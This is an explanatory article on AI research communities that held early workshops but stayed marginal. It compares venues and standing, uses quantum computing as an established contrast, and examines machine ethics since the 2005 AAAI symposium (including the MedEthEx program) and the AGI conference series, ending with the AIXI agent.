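# AI research communities that held early workshops but stayed marginal

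## Venues, standing and what makes a research community marginal

Research communities in artificial intelligence (AI) often form around a meeting of a few dozen people. Some grow into large subfields with professorships and funding programmes, while others keep meeting and stay small. Machine ethics, research on building machines that follow ethical principles, had its own symposium in November 2005. Researchers interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence, have met under that name since 2006 and run a conference series since 2008. About twenty years later, neither community has much standing in mainstream AI research.

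People who fund and organise science often read a first workshop as the start of a field's rise, and they have some grounds for it. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a review of the history of field-building for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2017) concluded that most of the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, conferences, fellowships and professorships, often work. Hosseini (2025) similarly credited the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society, with having "incubated numerous AI sub-disciplines and conferences" in the society's own *Call for AAAI-26 Bridge Program Proposals*. Neither statement comes with a count of the meetings that led to nothing. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly by whether helpful histories of them were available, and such histories are seldom written about fields that failed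 to grow.

A venue is a regular place to present work, such as a workshop, symposium, conference series or journal. Standing is recognition from the wider discipline, which shows in citations by outsiders, jobs, grants, teaching and papers at leading conferences. A marginal community has venues of its own but little standing, so it can hold early workshops and still be marginal. How strongly a venue indicates standing depends on who had to approve it.

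### How AI researchers meet

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. At the leading ones, reviewers from across the discipline judge each paper submitted to the main programme, or main track, and the conference publishes those it accepts in its proceedings. Several kinds of smaller venue exist around these conferences, and acceptance at each reflects a different degree of outside approval.

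Small symposia are the easiest venues to enter. AAAI runs a symposium series each spring and autumn, with about eight topics per round. For spring 2025, it asked for a proposal of two to five pages, a committee of preferably three or more people at different sites, and a list of people who had expressed interest, though they did not have to commit to attending. Two co-chairs reviewed the proposals. A topic had to interest some subcommunity of AAAI's members, and broader interest helped but was not required. The topic also had to lack a regular meeting, because AAAI considers that "topics that already have yearly conferences or workshops are inappropriate". AAAI applied the same rule in 2019, under the criterion "Lack of established venues on the topic", so a place in the series is strong evidence that a topic was not yet established.

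Once AAAI has approved a symposium's topic, the organisers choose the papers and participants, much as they did in 2005. Under AAAI's *Call for Papers* for a symposium on eldercare that year, people without a paper could send a one-page statement of interest and attend if there was room. Machine ethics was one of that autumn's eight symposia. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard complained in his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that its organisers had turned down his paper after poor reviewing, although they offered him a poster and a short abstract. This is only his side of the dispute, but it shows that the organisers decided what counted as good work in machine ethics that year. The format has changed little since. According to AAAI's *2026 Fall Symposium Series* (2026), symposia usually have 40 to 75 participants and last two and a half days, with places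 open to interested people on a first-come, first-served basis.

Workshops attached to a large conference are harder to get. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), among the largest in machine learning, accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for its December 2026 meeting, about 22 percent, and assigned at least two reviewers to each proposal (NeurIPS, 2026). In 2024 it accepted 56 of 204, about 27 percent (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*). These rates partly reflect how many rooms the organisers had, but a community that wins a slot has still persuaded some outsiders that its topic deserves a day-long workshop.

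*Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, asks proposers to explain why their workshop is needed now and how it differs from the hundreds that came before it. Membership in an existing series "neither helps nor hinders", so a tenth workshop on a topic carries no more official approval than a first. Workshop papers do not appear in the conference proceedings, so a researcher who presents at a NeurIPS workshop has not published a NeurIPS paper. Newcomers often miss this distinction, which hiring committees know well.

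An independent conference series, such as the AGI conferences, doesn't need a host's approval. The community appoints its own programme committee, finds a venue and a publisher, and reviews its own papers. Twenty years of such meetings are good evidence that a community can sustain itself, but little evidence of what outsiders think of it. Journals vary more, because a community can found and edit its own or submit papers to a general journal whose editors and referees have no obligation to it.

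| Venue | Who decides | What acceptance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Small symposium | The society's chairs choose topics; organisers choose papers | The topic is new and some members are curious about it |
| Workshop at a large conference | Reviewers and conference chairs choose topics; organisers choose papers | The topic looked timely that year |
| Independent conference series | The community's own programme committee | Insiders approve of the paper |
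| Journal | Editors and referees | Outside approval, if the editors are outsiders |
| Main track of a leading conference | Reviewers from across the discipline | Outsiders approve of the paper |

### Established fields, and quantum computing before and after 1994

The opposite pole also needs a definition. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied the histories of ten academic fields that aim to develop a technology, and asked when each became "self-sustaining". They use the word for a field that can attract the money and expertise it needs without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. Established has the same meaning here. Their definition has three core elements:

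- an expectation of consistent funding from diverse sources;
- many research groups that keep requesting funding for work in the area;
- a clear identity, meaning a group of researchers with shared goals and foundational knowledge who agree on the main problems.

Snodin and Kinniment treat mainstream respectability as a common feature of established fields but not a core one. A field could in principle be established with few admirers in its own discipline, if it had enough funders outside it. Established fields usually do have high standing, because the scientists who advise public funders tend to come from the mainstream.

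Their clearest example is quantum computing, the attempt to build computers that exploit the laws of quantum mechanics. They judge that the field became self-sustaining between 1993 and 1996. In 1993 there was some theoretical work, apparently funded by theoretical physics institutes and other basic science funders. By 1996, parts of the US government had begun to organise workshops and invite research proposals, and experimenters had recently built the first quantum logic gate, an elementary component of a quantum computer.

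Quantum computing had venues early on, but they did not make the field self-sustaining. *Quantum Computing @ MIT* (2020) dates the first conference on the physics of computation to 1981, when Paul Benioff described computers that work by quantum mechanics and Richard Feynman proposed one of the first models of such a computer. Shor (2022) recalls in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* that follow-up meetings were held in 1992, 1994 and 1996. A quantum computing paper also appeared at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, in June 1993.

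Quantum computing became less marginal after it produced a result that mattered to people outside the field. In April 1994 Peter Shor, then at Bell Labs, found a method by which a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. Widely used codes are secure only if that problem is hard for ordinary computers, and by August the US standards agency NIST had arranged a conference in response. A serious objection remained. The physicist Rolf Landauer had pointed out that quantum computers seemed unable to tolerate faults, so a calculation of a billion steps would need each step to be accurate to one part in a billion, which experimenters thought impossible. Shor and others then found codes that correct quantum errors, which greatly weakened the objection. In October 1995 the US Army Research Office invited funding proposals, with full versions due the next March, and offered applicants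 the proceedings of a workshop it had sponsored on quantum cryptography and quantum computing (ARO 1995).

Other accounts agree on the turning point. *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers* (2024) dates the start of the explosive growth in papers to around 1994. The physicist Christopher Fuchs writes in *My Struggles with the Block Universe* (2014), a collection of his letters, that Shor's algorithm began quantum computation as a field because "that's when outsiders widely started to pay attention to it". This agreement matters because Snodin and Kinniment describe their own verdicts as impressions and usually spent only 10 to 20 hours gathering data on each field.

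People with budgets arranged the NIST conference and the army's call after the result, because they wanted to know more. Workshops like these happen because a field already has standing. The 1981 conference brought together people who were already interested, thirteen years before the algorithm. A list of dates and titles doesn't distinguish these two kinds of meeting, so the order of events is useful for reading the history of any other field.

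### The signs of a marginal community

An outsider can roughly check whether a community is marginal by starting with citations to its work and separating those from inside the group from those outside it. A workable rule is to count as insiders anyone who has published at least twice in the community's venues, along with their regular co-authors. If a single appearance were enough, a well-known outsider who once gave an invited talk would be counted as an insider.

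Papers in the main tracks of leading conferences are a stronger sign of a field's standing, because outsiders have to approve each one. They still need to be counted over several years, because a single acceptance or rejection is weak evidence. The 1993 paper shows this for acceptances. In 1994 the STOC committee rejected Dan Simon's paper on a quantum algorithm, even though Shor was a member and argued for it. That paper gave Shor the idea from which his own algorithm grew.

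Doctoral students and academic posts show whether departments think a topic can support a career. If a student writes a thesis in the area and then has to change subject to find a job, that is evidence of the area's low standing, even if the thesis was excellent. Required courses are another sign of standing. According to Muehlhauser's account of bioethics, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey in 1972 required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984 about 84 percent of schools did. Public grants provide evidence that private gifts do not, because applicants usually have to convince a panel with no prior attachment to the topic, while one generous patron can fund a conference for years without anyone else being convinced.

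The last sign is whether the community can continue without its founders, as every established field has. It has yet to show this if the people who organised the first meeting still chair the committees, edit the proceedings and raise the money fifteen years later. Comparing early and recent committee lists reveals this dependence, but attendance figures do not.

A community is marginal if it has kept its own venues for about ten years or more and most of these signs remain weak. The ten-year threshold is a convention to avoid classing young communities as marginal. It gives a student who attended the first workshop time to finish a doctorate and look for a permanent post, which is about the earliest that hiring could reflect the community's influence.

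A marginal community can resemble a failed or dormant one. A failed community has stopped meeting and its members have given up the question. A dormant one is also inactive, but the problem is still open and a few people could revive the work. Research on RNA vaccines came close to dormancy. Snodin and Kinniment describe a "wilderness period" that followed unexpected safety problems and ended mostly through the efforts of two dedicated scientists. The end of a meeting is weak evidence of failure or dormancy. Shor recalls a workshop series on quantum computation in Turin that began with a handful of people and grew every year, until it no longer fitted its building and the organisers discontinued it.

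Size is a poor guide too. Some specialties with only thirty active researchers are respected, and the rest of the discipline reads their papers and their students find posts. The hardest case to classify is absorption, in which mainstream researchers take up a community's question, method or term while the community itself stays small. An observer who searches for the topic will find thousands of papers and conclude that the community succeeded. But marginality has to be judged by the standing of the community's own people and venues, so a community can remain marginal even when its ideas are widespread.

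### Two invented communities

Suppose community A has held fifteen annual conferences and published 600 papers in its own proceedings. Those papers have 4,000 citations, of which 3,800 come from people who publish regularly at the same conferences. One foundation provides most of the funding, two of the three founders still sit on the programme committee, and almost none of the members publish in the main tracks of leading conferences. Community B has never held a meeting. Its members have published 50 papers across several leading conferences, and these also have 4,000 citations, but 3,600 come from outsiders. The members hold posts at twelve universities and draw on several national grants.

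The outside share of citations distinguishes A, at 5 percent, from B, at 90 percent, while the total citation count does not. A is marginal despite its fifteen conferences. B has standing but no venue, so it cannot be marginal under the definition, though it may not be a community at all. It would pass Snodin and Kinniment's tests of diverse funding and many groups but might fail the test of identity, since people who never meet may not agree on the main problems.

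The measure could also mislead in this example. If 180 of A's 200 outside citations go to the paper that named the topic, outsiders know the name and perhaps use it, but have taken up little of the work that followed. Most of the citations could also come from critics. A citation count doesn't distinguish refutations from endorsements, so someone has to read at least a sample of the citing papers.

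### Standing with whom

Different judges can disagree about a research community's standing, as they did with cultured meat. In 2009 *Time* magazine named it among the year's 50 breakthrough ideas, but around the same time the Dutch government, a major funder for many years, cut its support. Snodin and Kinniment judge that in 2010 the field could still have faded into obscurity, although they call the case borderline.

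Muehlhauser describes how bioethicists, many of them trained as theologians or philosophers, became the recognised experts for government commissions and courts in the 1970s and 1980s. This annoyed many doctors, who thought medical expertise was essential to the subject. An observer who had asked only doctors would have badly underrated the field.

The main judges of an AI research community's standing are academic researchers, companies and the public. Companies can hire a community's members and adopt its vocabulary without any academic department noticing, and newspapers can make a topic famous while academics and companies ignore it. From here on, "standing" means standing among mainstream AI researchers, the people at universities and company laboratories who publish in the field's leading conferences and review for them.

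## Machine ethics after the 2005 AAAI symposium

The term "machine ethics" is older than the community that uses it. Waldrop (1987) opened the *AI Magazine* article *A Question of Responsibility* with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Waldrop argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers meant them to, and suggested that people might need a theory and practice of machine ethics. Little organised work followed for more than fifteen years.

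In 2004 the computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and their colleague Chris Armen presented the paper "Towards Machine Ethics" at an AAAI workshop on agent organisations. Michael Anderson later recalled that when he and Susan Anderson first had the idea, around 2000, most people thought ethical machines would remain science fiction. In November 2005 the three ran the AAAI Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics, the first meeting devoted to building ethics into autonomous systems. A grant from the US National Science Foundation helped to pay for their work.

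In the summer of 2006 the two Andersons, who had run the symposium, edited a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a general AI magazine, and several of the symposium's contributors wrote for it. In 2011 Cambridge University Press published *Machine Ethics*, a collection of essays also edited by the Andersons. Six years after the symposium, they still introduced the subject there as "a new field of research". It is normal for a young community to depend on two people, but it was not yet clear that machine ethics could continue without them.

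### Who came and what they proposed

The symposium brought together computer scientists and philosophers. The proceedings (AAAI 2005) contain 19 papers and a preface. Judging by their titles and their authors' other writing, about eight of the papers describe a way to build ethical behaviour into a machine. Most of the others are philosophical, including one on the ethical status of autonomous robots and one on the legal status of a "nonbiological machine".

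Several of the builders turned to logic. Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello worked with deontic logic, which formalises obligation and permission. They wanted to prove formally that a robot would take only permissible actions and perform every obligatory one. They left open which ethical code the robot should follow, because their concern was trust, and they thought such a proof was perhaps the best basis for it. Thomas Powers looked at whether a machine could apply Kant's categorical imperative. The machine would restate a plan as a rule for everyone, then check whether that rule contradicted the rules it had already accepted. He didn't settle why the older rules should take priority over a new one that contradicted them.

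Others started from examples. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed that a household robot should search the web for opinions about an action and count the approving and disapproving words near it. They reasoned that most people behave ethically without studying ethics. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and allowing to die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The network gave plausible answers on new cases, but Guarini concluded that a machine would still need principles to revise what it had learned. Bruce McLaren had written two programs that reason by comparing cases. One of them, SIROCCO, searches for past cases and professional codes relevant to a new problem in engineering ethics. It found relevant cases, but did worse than an ethics review board.

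Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit sorted these designs into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. In a top-down design, the programmer chooses an ethical theory and turns it into rules, as Powers did with Kant. The machine can then cite a rule as its reason, but moral philosophers disagree about which theory is right. In a bottom-up design, such as Guarini's network, the machine learns from examples. Nobody has to choose a theory, but the machine picks up any errors in the examples and may be unable to give reasons. Hybrid designs combine the two. *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), is based partly on this division.

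The philosopher James Moor sorted machines by the part that ethics plays in their behaviour. He brought an early version of his classification to the symposium and published a version with four kinds of agent in the 2006 special issue:

- Ethical-impact agents affect people without containing any ethics. A simple assembly-line robot does nothing right or wrong, but the worker it replaces has to find another job.
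- Implicit ethical agents have safety or reliability designed into them, as an aircraft's autopilot does.
- Explicit ethical agents draw on ethical knowledge or reasoning when they select an action.
- Full ethical agents make explicit ethical judgements and can justify them. At present only humans qualify, partly because they have consciousness and free will.

Most people in machine ethics wanted to build explicit ethical agents. The Andersons preferred these to implicit ones because an explicit agent can justify an action by citing a principle, and can apply the principle in situations its designers never foresaw.

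Critics objected that nothing without consciousness or free will can be a moral agent. The Andersons answered that doing the right thing is separate from being responsible for it. A machine could do what morality requires, and cite an acceptable principle for it, without anyone holding it to blame. This answer is enough for the engineering project, which needs only the right behaviour and the reason for it, but it leaves unclear whether such a machine should be called an "agent". Tolmeijer and colleagues complain that Moor never defined a moral agent, and that people could dispute whether an autopilot is an agent of any kind. They use "ethical machines" instead in their own survey.

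### A medical dilemma in numbers

The Andersons and Armen based their first program, Jeremy, on the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, for whom the right action is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains that a user rates how much pleasure or displeasure each person would get from an action, from 2 to −2, and how likely that is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. For example, an action with an even chance of delighting one person and a high chance of slightly annoying another scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2, and ranks above any alternative with a lower total.

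The arithmetic is easy, but most ethicists reject the theory behind it. For instance, it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. The team therefore turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. Ross listed seven, including keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. He offered only intuition for resolving conflicts between duties, and a program can't use that, so the team set out to learn a procedure from cases on which ethicists agree.

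Their second program, MedEthEx, deals with a single kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused the treatment a health professional recommended, and the professional must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

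In the program's first training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medicine. Accepting his refusal scores −2 on nonmaleficence, −2 on beneficence and +2 on autonomy, because the decision is fully his own. Trying again to persuade him scores +2, +2 and −1. The ethicists would accept his refusal, since a competent adult should have control over what happens to his body. Subtracting the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one gives −4, −4 and +3. The program learns from these differences across four training cases.

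| Why the patient refuses | Right action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious beliefs forbid a life-saving antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| He has heard false rumours about a drug that would only ease a virus's symptoms | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| He denies having the incurable cancer that chemotherapy would slow | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Depression makes him refuse safe surgery that could transform his life | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

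A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores. Anderson and colleagues say that such weights cannot express how the duties relate, and their own four cases confirm it, because no set of weights gets all of them right. If the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are *n*, *b* and *a*, the first case requires 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*) and the third requires *a* < *n* + *b*. Together these imply 3*a* > 4*a*, so *a* must be negative. But the second case requires *a* > *b* and the fourth requires *a* < 2*b*, which can both hold only if *a* is positive.

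The team used inductive logic programming instead, a form of machine learning that produces if-then rules from true and false examples. The four cases served as true examples, and the same cases with the two actions swapped served as false ones. The program begins with the assumption that every action is better than every other, which covers all the examples, true and false. It then narrows this until the rules cover every true example and no false one. It ended with four rules. One action is ethically preferable to another if the differences between them meet any of these conditions:

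- autonomy is at least 3;
- nonmaleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
- nonmaleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2;
- beneficence is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

The religious patient's case meets the first condition, so the program recommends accepting his refusal. If he instead refused the same antibiotic because of a false rumour that it is dangerous, his decision would not be fully autonomous, and accepting it would score only +1 on autonomy. Comparing "try again" with "accept" would then give differences of +4, +4 and −2, which meet the third and fourth conditions. The reverse comparison would give −4, −4 and +2, which meet none. The program would therefore recommend that the doctor try again, although the medical danger is the same.

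Under the rules, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or deprive the patient of a major benefit. The Andersons believed that nobody had stated this principle before. It is consistent with Ross's view that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good.

The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, based on three levels of harm, three levels of lost benefit and a decision that is either fully autonomous or not. After training on four, the program answered the other 14 correctly. This is a neat demonstration but weak evidence of a general method, since a person could write out all 18 answers by hand in a few minutes. The four training cases also lie close to the line between accepting and trying again, where examples are most informative. Four cases picked at random would often have taught the program less. The team based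 its standard for a correct answer on a book by two bioethicists and on the judgement of its own ethicist, whose views it took to reflect a consensus. People still had to turn each patient's situation into scores, which is arguably the hardest part of the judgement.

The team began with an adviser because they expected the public to more readily accept a machine that gives advice than one that acts. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, an article on ethical machines, cites the concern that with this approach, decision makers will leave the responsibility to the machine. If they do, there is less practical difference between a machine that advises and one that acts.

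The Andersons also applied the learned principle to EthEl, a design for a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. The scores change as the hours pass, and EthEl reminds the patient or alerts the overseer when that becomes the preferable action under the principle. The Andersons considered EthEl an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, though a minimal one in a narrow domain.

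### Hibbard's complaint about learning

Bill Hibbard thought the symposium had missed the most important method, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. The organisers had rejected his paper, so his criticism is best read as the view of a disappointed author. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he wrote that every paper on implementation except Guarini's worked in terms of logic. He considered reinforcement learning the essence of intelligence. He thought a truly intelligent machine would learn its own model of the world from experience, and he expected that model to override any ethics its designers had written in logic, so he concluded that the safe place for ethics was the reward.

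In his rejected paper, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) proposed rewarding machines for the long-term life satisfaction of all humans, with most attention to the least happy. He saw that a machine with these values might cause the deaths of inconsolably unhappy people, so he suggested that it keep counting the dead, at the lowest possible level of happiness. He also wanted a public movement to demand regulation of the motives of intelligent machines, and complained that the symposium had hardly discussed practical dangers such as mass unemployment.

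His description of the proceedings is too sweeping. Rzepka and Araki used word statistics from the web, and McLaren designed his programs to compare cases rather than use logical deduction. The narrower criticism, that nobody proposed putting ethics into the reward, fits everything known about the main proposals.

Later work in machine ethics moved towards Hibbard's method. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) starts from reinforcement learning but does not rely on the reward alone for ethics. Rewards attach numbers to the outcomes of actions, so they suit theories that judge actions purely by their consequences. It therefore adds a component that reasons explicitly about moral reasons, which is much closer to what the logicians of 2005 wanted. Hibbard was right about the direction of the technology, but even people who use rewards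 still disagree about whether ethics belongs there. There is no sign that machine ethicists took up reinforcement learning because of him, since it had become a standard method across AI.

### Later meetings

The community kept meeting, but under changing names and hosts. In 2012 philosophers of computing and AI researchers held a joint world congress with a track on ethics, morality, AI and mind. One of the track's three symposia was *The Machine Question*, whose organisers asked whether a machine could be a moral agent and whether it could have moral claims on people. The 2005 organisers had kept the second question, about how humans should treat machines, apart from machine ethics. In 2015 AAAI hosted a workshop on AI and ethics, a title by then broad enough to cover many subjects besides the behaviour of machines.

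The 2021 AAAI Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics came closest to a reunion of the 2005 meeting. In her report for AIhub, *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021), Marija Slavkovik, an AI researcher at the University of Bergen, traced much of the work in machine ethics to the 2005 meeting and wished she could have been there. More than 70 people took part online over three days, which is about the upper end for an AAAI symposium. The subject had therefore not outgrown the size of meeting at which it began sixteen years earlier, although the format itself limits attendance.

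Machine ethics was also only one theme of the programme, alongside the values AI ethics should serve and the policies that might put them into effect. Slavkovik describes AI ethics as a larger discipline that emerged after 2005 and that some, but not all, say includes machine ethics. In her account, one half of AI ethics aims to keep AI under adequate human oversight, through work on fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. The other half, where she places machine ethics, tries to build systems that behave according to the values of users and society. Researchers who wanted to automate moral reasoning could join a machine ethics community in 2005, but by 2021 they were a minority within the much larger AI ethics community.

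### What the surveys found

Tolmeijer and colleagues tried to find every ethical machine described in enough detail to build. They searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with "machine ethics" or one of six related terms, such as "robot ethics" and "artificial moral agents", with no limit on the date. The searches returned 706 results, some probably duplicates. After following up references and discarding purely theoretical work, the team had 49 papers describing 48 machines. Some of these dated from before the symposium, so worldwide output after it averaged at most about three machines a year.

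Only four of the 706 results came from AAAI's own publications, although AAAI had hosted the founding meeting. The search terms explain some of this, since papers on the same problem under another name would not have appeared. Even so, the low number means that few authors at AAAI's conferences were describing their work as machine ethics.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) found no consensus in machine ethics on which ethical theory suits any particular domain or which technique best implements a given theory. There was also no agreed way to check a finished system objectively, and researchers mostly tested their systems on dilemmas.

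Since the community began, machine ethicists have had no measure of progress like the error rate in speech recognition, which lets outsiders see an improvement without sharing the engineer's views. In 2000 Colin Allen and two colleagues suggested a comparative test in which a judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of a human's behaviour and one of a machine's, and says which is less moral. The machine passes if the judge does not pick it significantly more often than the human. Allen and his colleagues noted that people often behave badly, so a machine could pass and still fall short of what anyone would want from it. The Andersons preferred to compare machines with trained ethicists, but that only works where the ethicists agree.

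Recent work suggests that these difficulties persist, with researchers still proposing basic tools twenty years after the symposium. *ApplE* (2025) acknowledges successful implementations of ethics in AI systems, "albeit in narrower scopes", and proposes a formal catalogue of applied ethics for machines to use. In *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, Aijaz (2026) argues that people still lack a dedicated framework for challenging the morality of such systems. She proposes one with five grounds for a challenge, including whether the system can explain itself and how it performs when people evaluate it.

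### How marginal machine ethics is

Most signs suggest that machine ethics has low standing among mainstream AI researchers. The exceptions are its funding and its independence from its founders.

Citations are the least conclusive sign. Tolmeijer and colleagues call Moor's 2006 article "often-cited". *Black Box Deployed* (2025), which proposes criteria for artificial moral agents in the era of large language models, still cites it, along with Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines*. But both citing works are themselves about machine ethics, so they show that newcomers to the field read its founders and are poor evidence that researchers elsewhere in AI do.

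The machine ethics community seems to have published few papers at leading conferences. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) cites two good examples. Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein published a nine-page paper on ethically compliant decision making at AAAI's main conference in 2021. Mihail Stojanovski and three colleagues published a three-page paper at the leading conference on autonomous agents in 2024, which replaces the reward with moral worth. Both papers concern planning, the study of how a machine should choose a sequence of actions. Neither conference specialises in machine learning, the part of AI that grew most in these years. Many machine-learning researchers now study how language models handle moral questions, but few of them come from this community.

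Public bodies in the US and Switzerland have funded machine ethics, so the field has not relied on a single patron. Besides the National Science Foundation's grant to the Andersons, the US Office of Naval Research announced in 2014 that it would give university researchers $7.5 million over five years to study machine ethics in autonomous robots. The Swiss defence department and the Swiss National Science Foundation supported Tolmeijer and colleagues. But military funders may have their own reasons for wanting ethical robots, so a defence grant doesn't imply that AI researchers at large admire the work.

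People in Zurich, Dublin, Bergen and Delhi, none of whom organised the 2005 meeting, wrote the surveys, reports and proposals on machine ethics of the past few years. Editors outside the community have also published work on the subject. *ACM Computing Surveys*, a general computer science journal, published the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, and the *Proceedings of the IEEE* devoted a special issue to machine ethics in 2019. The Andersons wrote for a general audience in *Scientific American*, where they explained why Asimov's laws were inadequate and answered the objection that nobody can compute ethics.

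Machine ethics is better described as marginal than established, though its researchers don't talk only to each other. There is a fair case for calling it established, since it has diverse funders and many research groups, two of the three elements in Snodin and Kinniment's definition. The case is weakest on the third element, a clear identity. Machine ethicists broadly agree on their question but share little foundational knowledge about how to answer it, and some of their colleagues regard the subject as a branch of AI ethics. Their venues have been separate symposia, special issues and books rather than an annual conference, so a student who enters the field has no obvious place to present work each year.

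Machine ethics has a higher standing in philosophy, as expected of a subject that philosophers helped to found. Oxford University Press published *Moral Machines* in 2009, and the Cambridge collection followed two years later. But some philosophers doubt that the subject is coherent. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical survey, gives machine ethics one paragraph under its own heading and then declines to discuss it separately. It argues that a machine can "have an ethics" in a weak sense without reflecting on anything, but most people would not count that as having an ethics. In the strong sense, the machine must be a moral agent, and there may be no such machines at present.

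MedEthEx falls under the weak reading. It applies a principle and can cite it but does not reflect, so a philosopher may reasonably deny that it has an ethics. The Andersons could reply that a hospital needs sound advice with a reason attached, whether or not the program has an ethics. That reply defends machine ethics as engineering but gives philosophers less reason to treat it as a separate branch of philosophy.

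## The AGI conference series since 2008

Unlike machine ethicists, researchers in artificial general intelligence established an annual conference, so their history helps to show how much a regular meeting adds to a community's standing. Their main organiser has been Ben Goertzel, who trained as a mathematician and has run several small AI companies. In 2013 he described the community's origins to Muehlhauser in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. This is a founder's account of his own work, but he is frank about his motives.

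### From a book title to an annual conference

Goertzel privately used the phrase "real AI" for the systems he wanted to build, which would have general intelligence instead of doing one task well. Until about 2002 he thought looking for allies was hopeless. Then he sensed that attitudes were about to change, and began to edit a book of chapters by researchers with similar ambitions. His working title was "Real AI", but he knew this would annoy people, since programs that do one task are real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked the pizazz of "artificial life", but nobody sent him anything better. He learned afterwards that Mark Gubrud had already used the term in passing, in an article on future technologies.

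The idea of a conference came mainly from Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality. Goertzel persuaded him that AGI could solve the biological problems of extending life, and in 2005 asked him to raise money for research. Klein struggled to find investors and decided that he and Goertzel should first raise the profile of AGI. In May 2006 they held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, with researchers from Goertzel's fairly small network. They made it free so that the right people would come, and paid for it themselves, mostly with Klein's money. Goertzel says that a main goal of his community-building was to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. Many founders probably have similar motives, but his tied the AGI meetings to one person's research from the start.

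The workshop convinced Goertzel that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, that they hid to protect their reputations. He gives no names or numbers, and people who accept an invitation to an AGI workshop are not a representative sample of AI researchers. His claim is still plausible, given how often earlier promises of human-level AI had failed. If it is true, it also suggests a problem for the conference series, because publishing in AGI proceedings would have been riskier for a doctoral student than for a professor with a secure job.

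The organisers held the first full conference at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008, "in cooperation with AAAI", according to AGI Conference's *The First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-08)*. Working with AAAI let them advertise in its magazine and send postcards to its members, but the AGI community chose its own papers. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 49 papers under *AGI 2008*: 32 full papers, nine position statements and eight papers from a workshop held afterwards on the wider implications of AGI.

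Some contributors to the Memphis conference already had high standing in AI. John Laird wrote about Soar, a well-known model of human problem solving that he had worked on since the 1980s, and Peter Stone co-wrote a paper on transferring what a machine learns from one task to another. Selmer Bringsjord and Bill Hibbard, who had both tried to influence machine ethics three years earlier, also contributed.

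The name "AGI", however, implied a criticism of mainstream AI. The AGI Conference's *AGI-25* explains that the mainstream had turned to solving specific problems, so people who still pursued the field's original goal needed a new name.

### AIXI, NARS and the cognitive architectures

The most mathematical of the community's approaches is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Hutter wrote a chapter for Goertzel's book and has been a major figure at the conferences. AIXI interacts with an unknown environment in steps. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its formula for choosing an action amounts to four instructions:

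1. Consider every computer program that could be producing the environment, and discard those that don't reproduce everything observed so far.
2. Give each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight.
3. For each possible action, work out the total future reward under each program, assuming the agent will go on choosing in this way, and average the totals using the weights.
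4. Take the action with the highest average.

For example, suppose only two programs fit AIXI's experience, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. Action A earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is 8/9, or about 0.89. Action B earns 10 if the longer program is right and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is 10/9, or about 1.11. AIXI therefore takes action B. It gives simpler explanations more weight, but a large enough reward can lead it to act on a more complicated one.

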